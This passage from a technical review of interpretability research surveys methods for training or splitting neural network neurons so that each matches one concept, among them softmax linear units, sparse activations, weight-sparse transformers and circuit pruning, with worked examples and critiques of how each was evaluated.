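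The advice is sound for someone who already has a behaviour to explain and can write sentences that turn it on and off. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, and RelP finds the important ones quickly. The advice is less useful for someone who doesn't know what to look for, or who needs a detector for one concept, since a polysemantic neuron also responds to other concepts. If labelled examples of the concept exist, a direction fitted to them is often better than a neuron or an autoencoder feature. Arora and colleagues note that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries.

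An experiment could test the dispute directly by tracing the same behaviour with three equally faithful circuits, one made of MLP neurons, one of autoencoder features learned from the same activations, and one of randomly rotated axes. People who did not know which circuit they had would describe its units and then predict, on new kinds of text, when each unit would be active and what removing it would change. The best units would be those that led to the most accurate predictions, whatever the size of the circuit.

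## Training for interpretable neurons with activation functions and penalties

Researchers can change a model's design or training so that more of its neurons match concepts, rather than only interpreting the neurons of a finished model. Superposition gives a reason to expect the changed model to perform worse, since a model that devotes a whole neuron to each feature has room for fewer features. How much worse depends on the method and on how many neurons the model has.

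### The softmax linear unit

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLP blocks of language models with up to 50 billion parameters. Their ordinary models used GELU, which treats each neuron separately. The replacement, called the softmax linear unit or SoLU, makes the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of numbers that enter the function. Softmax gives each neuron a share, equal to e raised to the power of its number, divided by the sum of these powers over all neurons. The shares add up to 1. Each neuron outputs its number multiplied by its share.

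For the input (4, 1, 4, 1), e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ is about 2.7, so the four exponentials sum to about 114.6. A neuron with input 4 gets a share of 54.6/114.6, or 0.476, and a neuron with input 1 gets 0.024.

| Input | Shares | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 3.5, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 0.25 each |

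When one neuron has a much larger input than the others, SoLU reduces the others' outputs to nearly zero. When neurons have equal inputs, they weaken each other. This favours features that lie on a single neuron. For example, one feature might give four neurons the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and another might give them (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 4 and differ only in direction. SoLU returns about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) for the first, which keeps 95% of its length, and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for the second, which keeps 25%. If later layers need a strong signal, training should therefore tend to move important features onto single neurons.

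### The extra normalisation and its cost

With SoLU alone, the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the drop was larger for bigger models. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, which they thought might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier.

With the extra LayerNorm, the loss was usually within about 0.01 nats of the ordinary model's, out of a total of 1.6 to 3 nats. That difference is equivalent to changing the model's size by at most 5%. Results on other tests were also similar overall, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Training slowed by less than 1%.

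The LayerNorm also undoes part of SoLU's effect. It subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, so a vector that SoLU has shrunk comes out as large as any other. The next table, which leaves out LayerNorm's learned gains and offsets, shows this for an aligned feature, a spread-out feature and the sum of the two.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
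| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0.98, −0.02, 0.98, −0.02 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| 6, −2, 2, −2 | 5.9, 0.00, 0.04, 0.00 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58 |

All three vectors have length 2 after LayerNorm. The spread-out feature's full pattern reaches the next matrix when that feature is active alone, but it almost disappears when the aligned feature is active too. Elhage and colleagues describe the likely result as two tiers of features, in which the aligned ones dominate whenever they are present and the others matter mainly when no aligned feature is active.

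LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the neurons share, including the softmax denominator. The model therefore makes the same predictions as one that uses x · eˣ followed by LayerNorm. The denominator affects only the activations that researchers look at.

### Rating 660 neurons

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues compared ordinary and SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models, and another 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Three of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater took one or two minutes to read about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

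In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%. The model with only the extra LayerNorm was about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models, so some of the benefit may come from the normalisation.

The four smaller pairs of models include 240 neurons of each kind, and their 25-point gain is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9-point gain at 64 layers is about as large as its standard error, so the true gain may be zero. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't identify in two minutes. They also say SoLU may work less well in deep models.

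One rater, stricter than the other two, marked only about 20% of the ordinary neurons as interpretable but about 60% of the SoLU neurons. The researchers think this rater was less willing to ignore small activations. If so, a stricter definition of interpretability would make SoLU look better.

The bigger problem is that the raters saw only strong activations, taken from before the LayerNorm, while SoLU encourages neurons that seem to respond to one concept when strongly active but respond to others when weakly active. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they no longer considered the measure a good guide for designing monosemantic models, particularly once researchers start choosing designs that make each neuron's strong activations seem to match one concept.

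### Features that become harder to see

One of the researchers examined a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples, at all activation levels, by whether they fit this description. Among the weaker activations, far more examples failed to fit after the LayerNorm than before it. He knew which stage each example came from, and he examined only one neuron, but the result is what we would expect if LayerNorm enlarges spread-out features that SoLU has shrunk.

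Elhage and colleagues worry that this makes some features harder to study than in an ordinary model. These features may be essential to the model's predictions but almost invisible in the SoLU activations, so a researcher could wrongly believe that the visible features are the only ones. Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU an improvement because they could interpret many more neurons than before, including in the first MLP layer, where they had previously made almost no progress.

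Some of those neurons also passed a better test than reading examples. In a one-layer model, a neuron's output directly affects the scores for the next token, apart from a normalisation step, so researchers can calculate which tokens it makes more likely. One neuron was active on text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Its effect on the output also fit the base64 label, since it raised the scores of random-looking strings of upper and lower case letters and lowered those of common English words.

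SoLU also provides some evidence about why neurons are polysemantic. Performance fell when SoLU discouraged spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm allowed them again. Elhage and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence for superposition. The evidence would be stronger if the LayerNorm only rescaled the spread-out features, but it may also have made training easier, as the researchers had originally hoped.

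### Starting with negative biases

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, left the architecture alone and changed the starting point of training. Their small networks had to recover 512 artificial features from only 64 input numbers, each a fixed random mixture of the features. About eight features were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. The network computes

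h = ReLU(L₁x + b), y = L₂h

where x is the input, b a list of biases and y the reconstruction of the 512 features. The hidden layer usually had 1,024 neurons, so there were two for every feature.

They tested each neuron on all 512 features one at a time and divided its largest activation by the sum of its activations. A neuron counted as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss, but those trained at higher rates had many more monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The task therefore didn't determine whether neurons matched features.

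The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the highly polysemantic ones had positive biases. A rough calculation shows how a negative bias helps. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights point in the direction of one feature. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8, so eight other active features together shift the neuron's input by about 0.2 in either direction. With a bias of 0, this interference would activate the neuron about half the time. With a bias of −0.4, only interference more than twice the typical size would activate it, while the neuron's own feature at full strength would still produce an output of about 0.6. However, the neuron would not activate when its feature's strength is below 0.4.

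Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases at around −1. No neuron was active at first, so there was no gradient to learn from. They made the biases decay slowly towards 0 until neurons began to activate, and turned the decay off for the second half of training. Across a wide range of settings, this made 30% to 50% of the neurons monosemantic. With two neurons per feature, 50% is enough to give each feature its own neuron.

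Starting with negative biases left the loss about the same. An L1 penalty on the activations gave a similar loss and a similar number of monosemantic neurons, but it changes the training objective, so it harms performance if it is too strong. Negative starting biases affect only which solution training finds, though the decay rate needs tuning. Neurons become polysemantic if the decay is too fast, and training takes longer if it is too slow. On a harder task, computing absolute values, negative starting biases worked reliably only with a slow decay or a high learning rate.

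Even the most monosemantic networks kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons, 65 when the input had 64 numbers and 33 when it had 32. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons together compute a roughly linear function, which adjusts the network's confidence in its reconstruction. Someone who studied only the monosemantic neurons would miss that part of the computation, although the polysemantic ones are easy to find, unlike in SoLU models.

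### More neurons per layer

Whether monosemantic neurons made the loss worse depended on the width of the hidden layer. With 16 to 128 neurons, the negative biases made no visible difference to the loss. With 256 to 512 neurons, they made it slightly worse, and with more than 512, which is more than one per feature, they made it slightly better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons.

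But extra neurons require more computation, because the number of weights grows in proportion to the width of the layer. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that fully connected layers did better for the same amount of computation. Widening the layer also has limits. When about 128 of the 512 features were active at once, twice the number of values in the input, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.

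These networks are a favourable case for the method because the researchers knew there were 512 features and could choose the width accordingly, which nobody can do for a language model. Some language models, including the Llama family, also have no biases in their MLP blocks, so applying the method to them would require changing their architecture.

### Keeping only the strongest activations

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, combined wide layers with a strict limit on the number of active neurons in a small language model. After ReLU, each MLP layer keeps its K largest activations and sets the rest to 0. A later normalisation cannot enlarge these zeros, whereas it can enlarge the weak activations that SoLU only shrinks. A feature could still spread over several of the K neurons that remain active.

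They trained 35 five-layer models on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. Each model had a residual stream of 256 coordinates and MLP layers between 1 and 64 times as wide as the stream. Most of their experiments used a model with 8,192 neurons per layer, 8 of which were active on each token. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the passages that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to judge whether each of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

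| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the loss of the ordinary model with 1,024. Descriptions of its neurons scored 0.366 above chance, about three and a half times the ordinary model's 0.105. Width alone accounts for only a small part of this difference, since widening the ordinary model to 8,192 neurons closed little of the gap.

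To estimate how width and sparsity affect the loss, Korznikov and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 · M⁻⁰·⁰³⁸ · K⁻⁰·⁰¹⁵

where M is the width of the MLP layer divided by that of the residual stream. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. They see this as a path towards larger interpretable models. But some neurons in very wide and sparse layers are never used. With M at 64 and K at 8, 22.9% of the neurons were almost never active, even though the researchers regularly reset such neurons during training. It is also a long way from children's stories to the text that large models learn from, which contains far more rare features.

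The accuracy test favours the sparse model because its neurons are active on only about 0.1% of tokens on average, and a rare pattern is easier to tell from random text than a common one. A stricter test would count an ordinary neuron as active only on the 0.1% of tokens where its activation is strongest. If the two models then scored similarly, the main benefit of the limit would be removing weak activations rather than changing what the neurons respond to most. That would still be useful, because a description of the strong activations would then cover everything the neuron does.

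Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate a sparse one. Each neuron in the ordinary layer combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, which shows how fitting the same computation into fewer neurons makes them polysemantic.

The sparse model can also be used to test methods that learn directions. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's outputs should recover the vectors that the layer's neurons add to the residual stream, since each output is a sum of eight of them. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's vector and the closest learned direction was only 0.465, even though the autoencoder matched the layer in its number of units and the number active. Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The best of 8,192 random directions in this space would reach about 0.25, so the autoencoder had learned something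 about the neurons but was far from recovering them.

### Inhibiting monosemantic neurons

*Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023) proposes that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. It starts from the observation that removing the French neurons in Pythia harms a small model much more than a large one. This fits the hypothesis, but other neurons in the larger model could also be making up for the loss.

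To find monosemantic neurons during training, they score how unusual a neuron's current value z is:

φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

where z̄ is the neuron's average value and S² its variance. This is cheap to compute and needs no list of concepts, but it measures how rarely a neuron is active, not how many concepts it responds to. For a neuron that is 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 otherwise, the score when it is active works out to (1 − p)/p. A French neuron scores 99 if 1% of the text is French and only 1 if half of it is. A neuron that responds to five unrelated things, each on 0.2% of inputs, also scores 99.

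Wang and colleagues then discourage the neurons that score highest. Suppose a neuron is normally at 1 and rises to 7 for texts about cats. Simply passing on 1 instead of 7 forces the later layers to manage without the neuron, but it may also have the opposite of the intended effect on the earlier layers. The model now does worse on cats, so the gradient calls for a higher value, and training may push the neuron from 7 towards 8. To prevent this, they replace z by

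z′ = −z + (z̄ + z)

where training treats the part in brackets as a constant. The value passed on is still z̄, or 1, but the gradient now has the opposite sign, so the same update pushes the neuron from 7 towards 6. They remove this step after training.

They tested the method on existing language, image and rainfall forecasting models. BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, rose from 79.6 to 80.2 without tuning and to 80.5 with it. The accuracy of three image models rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points with tuning. The rainfall model's errors barely changed without tuning. With tuning, one measure of error fell by about 0.5% and the other by about 4%.

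These gains are small, though Wang and colleagues report that they are statistically significant. Without tuning, over three quarters of the net gain on GLUE came from two of its smaller tasks, one on grammaticality and one on whether one sentence follows from another. Hiding the neuron's value without reversing the gradient raised the average only to 79.8, and blocking the gradient left it at 79.6, so the reversal seems to matter. Wang and colleagues did not test reversing the gradient for randomly chosen neurons, which would show whether the benefit comes from discouraging rarely active neurons or from the disturbance itself.

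*Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) applies the idea to language models during their main training. It replaces the direct intervention with a penalty and an adjustable threshold, and reports better performance for Pythia models of several sizes. If that result is robust, it is more relevant than the BERT result, because BERT had already finished its main training.

### Encouraging monosemantic neurons

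*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It first questions the link between monosemanticity and model size. By a measure based on neurons' biases and incoming weights, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is more monosemantic than the 6.9-billion one, but the 1-billion model is less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. The larger GPT-2 models also score higher than a medium one. Yan and colleagues see no clear relationship, and they point out that different models also differ in their training.

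They therefore study changes within a single model during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the preferred one. In three GPT-2 models, DPO raised their measure of monosemanticity in the earlier layers. They then added a penalty to DPO,

|zzᵀ − I|²

where z contains the normalised MLP activations and I is the matrix with 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The penalty is 0 when all correlations between the activations have disappeared. Yan and colleagues call the combination DecPO and compare it with ordinary DPO and with an L1 penalty on activations. The scores are the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 judged to meet the criteria for each dataset.

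| Model | Toxicity: DPO, L1, DecPO | Reframing negative thoughts: DPO, L1, DecPO | Sycophancy: DPO, L1, DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.0, 50.0, 56.0 | 45.6, 47.8, 53.3 | 11.1, 13.3, 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 30.0, 28.0, 43.0 | 69.5, 62.8, 75.8 | 68.0, 67.0, 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 56.0, 58.0, 57.0 | 78.3, 83.6, 84.2 | 13.3, 11.1, 17.8 |

DecPO beat DPO in all nine comparisons and the L1 penalty in eight. The improvements are much larger than those of Wang and colleagues, though smaller for Llama 3. They also depend heavily on which layer receives the penalty. The best layers were in the middle for toxicity and near the start for reframing. If the researchers chose the layer by its results on the same test, some of DecPO's lead comes from that choice.

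The weak point in the argument is the link between decorrelation and monosemantic neurons. Yan and colleagues measure decorrelation by comparing the activation vectors of different inputs, and rotating those vectors doesn't change the angles between them. A model with one concept per neuron would therefore get the same score as a rotated version in which every neuron mixes many concepts.

Comparing neurons with each other wouldn't solve this. In the earlier example of a layer turned by 45 degrees, the neurons were 0.71 s + 0.71 f and −0.71 s + 0.71 f, where s is sentiment and f is French. If s and f are independent and vary equally, the covariance of the two neurons is half the variance of f minus half the variance of s, which is 0. The neurons are therefore uncorrelated even though each one mixes both concepts.

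Yan and colleagues offer another explanation for their gains that doesn't involve single neurons. DPO tends to overfit when there are few examples, and the penalty makes the model keep more varied representations of its inputs. This explanation seems more likely than a benefit from monosemantic neurons. They also report that activations varied more from one neuron to another under DecPO, and they take this as a sign that fewer neurons are active. This variation does depend on the choice of axes, so it is relevant to single neurons, but a few neurons with large activations could produce it without matching any concept.

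### What the dispute is about

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of interpretability research, treats whether monosemanticity helps or harms performance as unsettled. The two sides hardly contradict each other, though. Wang and colleagues discourage unusual values in single neurons, Yan and colleagues discourage similar activations for different inputs, and a model could benefit from both changes at once. Neither experiment shows how many concepts a neuron responds to before and after the change.

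The experiments that do vary what neurons respond to suggest that monosemantic neurons are not harmful in themselves, but usually reduce performance when a model's width is fixed. With the number of neurons unchanged, SoLU without the extra LayerNorm reduced performance as much as making the model 30% to 50% smaller. The sparse transformer made up for its limit on activity with eight times as many neurons, and the toy networks did slightly better with monosemantic neurons once they had more neurons than features.

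A direct test would train language models of several widths with and without a method such as the limit on active neurons, and compare their performance for the same amount of computation. Korznikov and colleagues come closest to this test, but they match their models by loss or by width. The extra width of their sparse model could add little computation only if software skipped the inactive neurons.

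### Splitting neurons after training

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids the loss in performance by leaving the model's function unchanged. It replaces a polysemantic neuron with several subunits whose activations always add up to the original neuron's. The method was developed mainly for vision models that are already trained.

1. Collect the image regions that activate the neuron most strongly.
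2. For each region, multiply every incoming weight by the activation it receives. This shows how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed.
3. Group regions with similar patterns of contributions. The clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups itself, and each group becomes a subunit.
4. Give each incoming weight to the subunit for which it matters clearly more than for the others. If no subunit or set of subunits stands out, divide the weight equally among all of them.

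For example, a neuron that responds to dogs and violins might have incoming weights (2, 3, 1), where the first neuron of the previous layer is active for dogs, the second for violins and the third for both. The neuron is split into a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). If an image of a dog produces activations (1, 0, 1) in the previous layer, the dog subunit gives 2.5 and the violin subunit gives 0.5. Their sum is 3, the same as with the original weights. The network adds the subunits before it applies the nonlinear function, so all its outputs stay the same.

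Unlike a sparse autoencoder, DUNE leaves no reconstruction error, which is an advantage when the model's behaviour must stay intact. Bağcı and colleagues report that its subunits respond to a single concept at least about as consistently as those of other methods. They also use the subunits to steer a model that processes both images and text.

But an exact sum doesn't guarantee that the parts are meaningful. DUNE can separate two concepts only if they reach the neuron through different neurons in the previous layer. If every neuron there responded equally to dogs and violins, no weight would clearly belong to either concept, and halving each weight would produce two identical subunits, each with half the original activation. DUNE also finds its groups among the strongest activations in a chosen set of images, so it can miss concepts that activate the neuron only weakly or don't appear in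 those images.

This may limit DUNE more in language models than in vision models. If superposition is severe in every MLP layer, and the residual stream between the layers has no special axes, a neuron's inputs are probably mixed too. Researchers could check this by applying DUNE to both an ordinary language model and a sparse one such as Korznikov's, and comparing how well descriptions of the subunits predict the subunits' activations on new text.

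## Training for interpretable neurons with sparse weights, experts and labelled concepts

DUNE can separate two concepts in a neuron only if they arrive through different connections. A more radical approach is to give the model so few connections that mixing concepts would use up too many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

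Such a limit on weights differs from a limit on active neurons. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes sparse activations, where each feature is active only occasionally, from sparse weights, where most units have no connection to most others. Sparse weights also rule out most interference weights, which are the useless connections between features that superposition causes in an ordinary model.

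### Holding weights at zero

At each training step, AdamW, a variant of Adam, first updates all the weights, including those at zero. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the procedure keeps two weights in a matrix of four and the update produces (0.88, 0.05, −0.48, 0.10), the result is (0.88, 0, −0.48, 0).

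A weight set to zero can become nonzero again only if a single update makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight, because it restarts from zero at every step. This may be why it helps to start with all the weights and reduce their number gradually over the first half of training, as Gao and colleagues do. They also keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, so that fewer neurons become permanently inactive. They limit activity mildly, keeping only the largest quarter of the values at each point in the network.

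### Why few connections discourage mixing

If a model represents "inside a string" on one coordinate of the residual stream, a neuron that uses this feature needs one incoming weight for it. If the model spreads the feature over 100 coordinates, every neuron that uses it needs 100 weights. An ordinary model has those weights anyway, but a sparse model would have fewer nonzero weights left for other computations. Sharing a neuron between concepts also uses up connections. If a neuron responds to both quotes and brackets, a later unit that needs only the quotes must have a second connection to cancel the response to brackets.

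The limit on nonzero weights also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, which the architecture alone does not. It does this by breaking the rotational symmetry that makes the stream's axes arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. Rotating a row of weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has twice as many nonzero entries. In a stream with 2,048 coordinates, a random rotation would make nearly every weight nonzero and so violate the limit. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs is still allowed, because neither changes the number of nonzero weights.

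Gao and colleagues found that the kurtosis of the residual stream rose as they made the weights sparser, which fits this argument. But the Adam optimizer also raises kurtosis, and high kurtosis doesn't show that a coordinate has a meaning. The argument predicts only that units will have few connections, and such units could still represent something people have no name for. Gao and colleagues report that, particularly on harder tasks, their circuits still contain concepts spread over several units that also have other functions.

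### Pruning to a circuit

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The search attaches an on-off switch to every MLP neuron, every query, key and value coordinate, and every point where a block reads or writes a coordinate of the residual stream. A switched-off unit stays fixed at its average activation over the training text. An optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce both the task loss and the number of units that are on. Since an on-off switch has no useful slope, the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve instead.

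A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights that connect its units. When a sparse and a dense model had about the same loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Removing only a circuit from the sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

Part of the factor of 16 comes from how circuit size is counted. If ten neurons read from ten coordinates, a dense model has 100 connections between them and a sparse model has far fewer, even if both models need the same 20 units. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows this problem in a vision transformer whose weights were pruned after training. Removing 70% of the weights shrank its circuits by a factor of about 3, and removing 90% shrank them by a factor of about 9. Deleting weights at random would shrink any fixed circuit by factors of 3.3 and 10, so the circuits had not become smaller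 as a share of the remaining weights.

The comparison also measures the dense model along the coordinates of its residual stream, which are arbitrary. Arora and colleagues found small circuits of MLP neurons in an ordinary model, which shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter. The factor of 16 is therefore a poor guide to how much easier the MLP neurons have become to interpret.

### How one circuit closes a string

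A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for predicting the closing quote has 12 units and 9 connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps, and the paper identifies the units.

1. The token embeddings put double quotes on one coordinate of the residual stream and single quotes on another.
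2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these coordinates. Neuron 985 is positive for either kind of quote. Neuron 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. In layer 10, an attention head uses the output of neuron 985 as its key and that of neuron 460 as its value. The query at the last token is practically constant, so the head attends to the opening quote regardless of the text in between, and copies the sign of neuron 460 to the last token.
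4. A positive sign raises the score of the double closing quote, and a negative sign that of the single one.

If the weights in the second step were all the same size, the two neurons would hold "double plus single" and "double minus single", the same 45-degree turn that made the neurons in the sentiment and French example impossible to name. Here the axes can be named both before the turn ("double quote", "single quote") and after it ("any quote", "which quote"), so a nameable neuron doesn't prove that its axis is the only natural one for the concept. The model seems to have learned the axes that the next step needs, since the key has to detect a quote and the value has to identify which kind it is.

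Gao and colleagues also checked the units on the whole range of training text and found that only some kept exactly the same meaning. The key, the value and the two neurons together have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of them, so these units could have other uses.

### Counting brackets

The circuit for nested lists gives better evidence, because it led to a prediction about the whole model. The task is to choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention coordinate detects opening brackets. The head averages its value over the preceding tokens and writes the result to coordinate 1249 of the residual stream, which represents nesting depth. A later head is active only if this value is high enough, and then raises the score of the double bracket.

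An average is an unreliable way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Over 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 and a flat list with one averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens and still has two open brackets, its average falls to 0.05, so the model should misclassify it as flat.

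The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists as the value of coordinate 1249 shrank. Unmatched brackets in a code comment caused the opposite mistake, making the model treat a flat list as nested. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. The explanation thus predicted mistakes on new kinds of text, which few neuron labels have been tested on.

However, the diagram is incomplete, because the researchers removed by hand components they judged redundant and rescaled others to compensate. The omitted units include 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention coordinates, with another 1,217 connections. The researchers also chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

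### What sparse weights cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On the H100, a common graphics processor, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software could make weight-sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues expect them never to be as efficient as dense ones.

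Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, because the weights can be placed in more ways and each neuron has fewer of them. Extra width similarly made up for the limit on activations in models with sparse activations. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

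### Bridges to a dense model

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with a set of "bridges", one before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones and a decoder that converts them back. The training rewards accurate text prediction, accurate conversion between the two models' activations, and good predictions from hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through.

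In one test with four-layer models, a coordinate of the sparse model encoded whether a string had opened with a single or double quote. The researchers gave both models a double-quoted string, changed that coordinate to its value for a single quote, and passed the change through the decoder to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A second test, on a coordinate that encoded whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

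The decoder turns one coordinate of the sparse model into a mixture of many coordinates of the dense model. Success therefore means that the dense model has a direction for the type of quote, but not that any of its neurons matches the concept. One could also find this direction from labelled examples.

### A replication that questions the circuits

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the main experiment on three tasks, using models trained on SimpleStories, a collection of simple English stories.

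| Task | Form of the text | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | "when Rita" does something | "she" or "he" |
| Indirect objects | "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" | "him" or "her" |
| Questions | A short sentence | A question mark or a full stop |

When circuits were measured by their number of units, the sparse models still had smaller ones than the dense model on the first two tasks, so Gao's result doesn't depend entirely on counting connections. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four findings suggest that they can misrepresent the models they come from.

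Pruning could find a circuit for a behaviour that the model doesn't have. The researcher changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough to give the right word more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for the real task. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 units out of 10,000, so some of them may produce the required output by luck.

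Another pruned circuit omits an important step of the full model, in which an attention head attends from the last token back to the name. The circuit has no queries or keys for this head, so the head attends to all tokens equally. The circuit still works because the values that remain are large on names and tiny everywhere else.

Pruning also changed the meaning of some units. One unit was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. A label based on such a unit's activations in the pruned model would have described behaviour that pruning created.

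Circuits that reached the target loss during pruning could still fail on new inputs. In the examples used for pruning on indirect objects, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on different-gender sentences and 0.81 on same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these produced circuits that had the wrong rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near 0 on the same-gender sentences.

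Normalisation may be one cause. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step then scales up what is left, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient. Holding the normalisation factors at their values in the full model led to much larger circuits. It improved generalisation in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

The replication's author points out that the criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. The replication also replaced removed units with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Averages gave circuits of about 100 units for the pronoun task and may have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that replacing units with averages is an imperfect test, and that their circuits would fail a stricter one in which irrelevant units are given values from other texts. The criticism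 weakens the comparison of circuit sizes, since circuits that small may be partly a product of the search. It weakens the account of bracket counting much less, because that account correctly predicted errors of the unpruned model.

### Describing single weights

Weight-sparse transformers can also be studied without searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for where each weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

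To test a rule, they removed the weight, restored it only where the rule applied, and calculated what share of the damage this repaired. They also tried restoring it only where the rule did not apply. A good rule repairs at least 75% of the damage in the first case and at most 25% in the second, and applies to no more than half of all tokens. They tested the rules on text that was not used to write them, using either one sample or ten.

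| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| The replication's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| The replication's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
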